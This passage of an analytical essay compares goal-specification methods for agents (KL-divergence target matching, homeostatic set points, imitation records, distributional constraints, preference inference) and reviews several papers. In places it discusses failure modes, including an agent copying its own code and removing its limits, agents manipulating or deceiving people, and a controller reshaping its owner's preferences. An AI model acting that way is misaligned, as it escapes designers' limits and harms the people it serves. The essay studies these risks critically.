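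Agents without intermediate goals also came to rate some failing plans above successful ones. Torresan and colleagues trace this to the KL divergence. An agent that has rarely tried a plan is uncertain where it leads, so it spreads its prediction over many squares. A spread-out prediction has a lower divergence from a target concentrated on one square than a confident prediction of the wrong square. A successful plan passes through three squares that are not the final goal, and each one raises the plan's divergence.

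To see how large this effect can be, suppose the target gives probability 0.92 to the goal and 0.01 to each of the other eight squares. One plan certainly succeeds. Another is so unfamiliar that the agent considers all nine squares equally likely at every step. The table shows each plan's total score over the four moves, in nats, where lower is better.

| Plan | Matching, with intermediate goals | Matching, final goal only | Maximizing, final goal only |
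|---|---|---|---|
| Known to succeed | 0.3 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Unfamiliar | 7.6 | 7.6 | 16.4 |

Without intermediate goals, the matcher prefers the unfamiliar plan because the entropy term rewards it for being uncertain. The maximizer, which has no such reward, prefers the plan that works. In the experiment, agents usually reached the goal anyway, because they chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that included it at that step.

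Soft intermediate goals had a different problem. Moves were deterministic, so the agent was always on exactly one square, and no plan could match a target spread over several. Successful and failing plans both had divergences between 2 and 4 nats. A soft target can therefore make it harder for an agent to tell good plans from bad ones if the environment can't produce the target's spread of outcomes.

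Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying preferences effectively corresponds to designing a reward function. They compare hard and soft targets to rare and frequent rewards, and intermediate goals to the extra rewards that guide a learner towards a distant goal. They are right about the designer's work, since the best agents succeeded because someone already knew a route and wrote it down, which would be impossible in many real tasks. But the agents behave differently. With only a final goal and the same numbers, a maximizer chooses the successful plan and a matcher chooses the unfamiliar one, so a designer can't simply reuse a reward that worked for a maximizer.

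### Set points

Instead of listing probabilities, a designer can write down set points, as engineers do for thermostats. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas (2025) recommends giving an agent many such goals at once. The agent's loss is a weighted sum of the squared distances from the set points. Squaring discourages the agent from neglecting one goal for the others. With weights of 1, the loss is 4 + 4 = 8 if two rooms are each 2 degrees off, but 16 if one room is at its set point and the other is 4 degrees off.

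A set point also defines a target distribution. If we turn the negative loss into a target in the usual way, each goal becomes a bell curve centred on its set point, and a larger weight makes the curve narrower. If the set point is 20 degrees and the standard deviation is 1 degree, a maximizer keeps the room as close to 20 degrees as it can, while a matcher lets the temperature vary so that about a third of readings are more than a degree off.

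Pihlakas expects an agent with set points to become idle once it has met them, and to accept new ones because it assumes from the start that they may change. A commenter objected that a "lazy" agent whose task is to have exactly 100 paperclips could copy its code, remove the laziness and leave the copy to make the result ever more certain. Pihlakas replied that creating such a copy has drawbacks, that an agent should have many goals instead of one, and that set points are necessary for safety but not sufficient. The objection is still serious for a matcher, which can have a reason to secure its target even after reaching it.

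Pihlakas also lists decisions that set points leave open. An agent that tries to keep food and water perfectly balanced at all times will spend its time running between them, so the designer has to decide how long an imbalance may last. An impossible goal always has the largest deviation and can take up all the agent's effort, so the designer has to decide when the agent should give up on it. Some prohibitions may need absolute priority. A list of set points looks shorter than a reward function mainly because it leaves out these decisions.

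*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) presents eight test environments built around such goals. In the simpler text-based tests by Pihlakas and Kuriakose, both language models mostly stayed near the set point when regulating one quantity but struggled with two. In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini added increasing amounts until one quantity was 10,978 above its set point of 100.

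The reward in that test also included a point for every unit the model added, so it was not purely homeostatic. That bonus doesn't explain the failure, because on one of its last moves the model earned 325 points for adding 325 units and lost about 110,000 for exceeding the set point. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been continuing the pattern of their own recent moves.

### Records of ordinary life

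A designer can also copy the target from records of people doing the task. The designer then doesn't have to list goals, and the records reflect many standards that nobody would think to write down, such as not driving across a lawn. But they also include the things that ordinarily go wrong.

Suppose human couriers hit a parked car in 3 of every 10,000 deliveries, and the robot can drive without ever hitting one. If the robot's target is the couriers' record, hitting no cars in 10,000 independent deliveries gives a divergence of 3 nats from that target. The robot would match its target more closely if it occasionally hit a car. An imitator of the couriers would cause the same number of accidents, but a matcher would cause them even after it became a better driver than the couriers.

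Deleting the collisions from the records doesn't solve the problem, because the behaviour that caused them is still in the records. Suppose couriers speed on 20% of their trips and hit parked cars more than twice as often when they do. After the designer deletes the trips that ended in a collision, couriers still speed on 19.99% of the rest. The designer then has to decide whether to delete the other speeding trips as well, including those where a courier sped to deliver urgent medicine.

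The records can show how often couriers speed, but not whether speeding is a fault, a reasonable risk or part of the job. Someone has to make that value judgement, just as someone does when designing a reward. Starting from records reduces the number of such judgements, since the designer can leave most of the behaviour alone. But it also makes the remaining ones easier to overlook, because any fault that nobody deletes becomes part of the goal.

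### Required proportions

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) presents a method for changing selected features of a base distribution while otherwise staying as close to it as possible. The designer states what share of outputs should have each feature. For example, they might require that all of a language model's texts be about sports and that half mention a female character. The method then picks the distribution with these proportions that has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, which is unique if the requirements are compatible.

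This distribution has a familiar form. For a requirement about shares, such as half of the texts, the target is

τ(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + …)

where p₀ is the base and φ₁(x) is 1 if text x has the first feature and 0 if it doesn't. The numbers λ act as rewards for the features, but the designer doesn't have to choose them. An algorithm draws samples from the base, weights them by the exponential and adjusts the λs until the weighted shares are right. A requirement that applies to every text simply removes the texts that violate it and rescales the others.

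*Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) uses the example of a model that should write biographies only of scientists, half of them women. Suppose 10% of the base model's biographies of scientists are about women. The method then multiplies the odds that the subject is a woman by nine, so λ = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. This doesn't change how the model writes about women scientists. If 30% of those biographies dwell on the women's families, that share stays at 30% unless the designer adds another requirement.

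Stating proportions suits goals that are about proportions. A fixed reward can express such goals only if it is combined with a penalty for departing from a base distribution. The method can also set an upper limit without making that limit the target. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot requires that at most 10% of parcels break, and 2% break under the base distribution. The closest acceptable distribution is then the base, so the robot no longer aims to break 10% of parcels, although a matcher would still aim to break 2%.

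The method has two weaknesses in practice. First, a classifier usually decides whether a text has a feature, so the classifier's mistakes become part of the target. Second, the trained model may not match the target. Khalifa and colleagues train it using the KL divergence averaged over the target instead of over the model. As in the example of the robot that starts fires, this direction only mildly discourages outputs to which the target gives zero probability, so the model may still write a few texts that aren't about sports even if the target excludes them all.

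### Inferring what people want

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent should learn people's preferences by learning how they model the world. In active inference, a person's model includes how that person thinks things should be. The paper defines harm to a person as the surprisal of what happens to them under their own model, so events that are likely under that model count as little harm.

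One example is a sketch of Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to injure people or let them come to harm. The agent predicts how much harm a person will suffer under each plan, compares this prediction with a target distribution over harm, and adds a penalty for ambiguity. The suggested target is either a distribution whose probability falls exponentially as harm rises or one that favours well-being above some threshold.

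An agent that takes the first suggestion literally will not try to eliminate harm. When the target is proportional to e^(−h), where h is the harm in nats, the average harm under the target is 1 nat, and 5% of outcomes involve more than 3 nats. A plan that produces exactly this distribution has zero divergence from the target, so the agent prefers it to a plan that guarantees no harm. A steeper curve would reduce the average harm, but the agent would still prefer some harm to none. A maximizing objective with the same target would favour zero harm, so it is a better choice here.

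The paper also proposes a flat target for everything except harm, and predicts that this will leave the agent's behaviour largely unchanged. Under a KL divergence, a flat target would instead give the agent a reason to randomize, as it did for the garden gates. The agent would then learn preferences about these other variables from experience, which would expose it to goal drift.

Another problem with defining harm as surprisal is that a patient who has come to expect constant pain would count as less harmed by it, unless the agent can separate what the patient expects from what the patient wants. An unexpected recovery might even count as harmful.

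Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built agents that can learn other agents' models in the way the proposal requires. They also acknowledge that an agent that understands people well could use that understanding to manipulate them, and that even a benevolent one might deceive people for their own good. When an agent serves many people, the designer has to choose a joint target for all of them. Da Costa and colleagues mention treating everyone equally and independently, but call the choice a complex ethical and societal question. The agent's inferences can provide information about what each person wants, but they don't determine how to deal with conflicts.

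*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) objects to the assumption that people have a fixed set of preferences to infer. Drawing on psychology and economics, Kanwal and Tran argue that preferences have several layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, which can conflict. Preferences also change with age, hunger and circumstances. Asking people about their preferences can shape them too. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although both rates carry the same information.

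This objection also applies to inferred rewards. For matching, it means that an agent whose target is whatever distribution a person currently prefers can lower the divergence by changing the person's preferences. A heating controller that can only keep a room mild might gradually get its owner so used to mild temperatures that the owner no longer wants cool or warm hours. Freezing the target removes that incentive, but the controller would then keep following the old target even if the owner had changed their mind for good reasons.

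Kanwal and Tran want designers to regulate how AI systems influence people's preferences, for instance by requiring that people endorse the changes on reflection. A target distribution over whole histories could include these changes, but the designer would then have to specify how probable each one should be, which is harder than specifying a temperature.

### Inspecting the goal

A written target might still be easier to check than a goal hidden in a neural network. Wilson and colleagues argue that an active inference agent keeps its beliefs, preferences, predictions and plan scores as explicit probabilities, so an observer can read them and reconstruct why the agent chose an action. If the agent behaves unexpectedly, the cause must be a wrong belief, an unusual preference or a mistaken assumption in its model, since the rule for choosing plans is known.

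Their maze has only four possible observations, and they set the agent's beliefs by hand, so it shows only that a very simple agent can be inspected. The grid experiments are better evidence, because Torresan and colleagues used this kind of inspection to work out why failing plans looked attractive to the agent. They separated the parts of each plan's score and found that the cause was the agent's uncertainty about where those plans led.

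The same experiments also show that a designer checking a target has to examine the agent's model and decision rule as well, and preferably run the agent. A table with nearly all the probability on the goal square looks correct by itself, and the fault appeared only when the agent combined that table with uncertain predictions and a KL divergence.

Larger agents lose some of the advantage. When a neural network learns the hidden states, they may not correspond to anything a person would recognize, which makes preferences over them hard to read. Many designers avoid this by making reward the preferred observation, which is easy to read but still requires someone to write the reward function.
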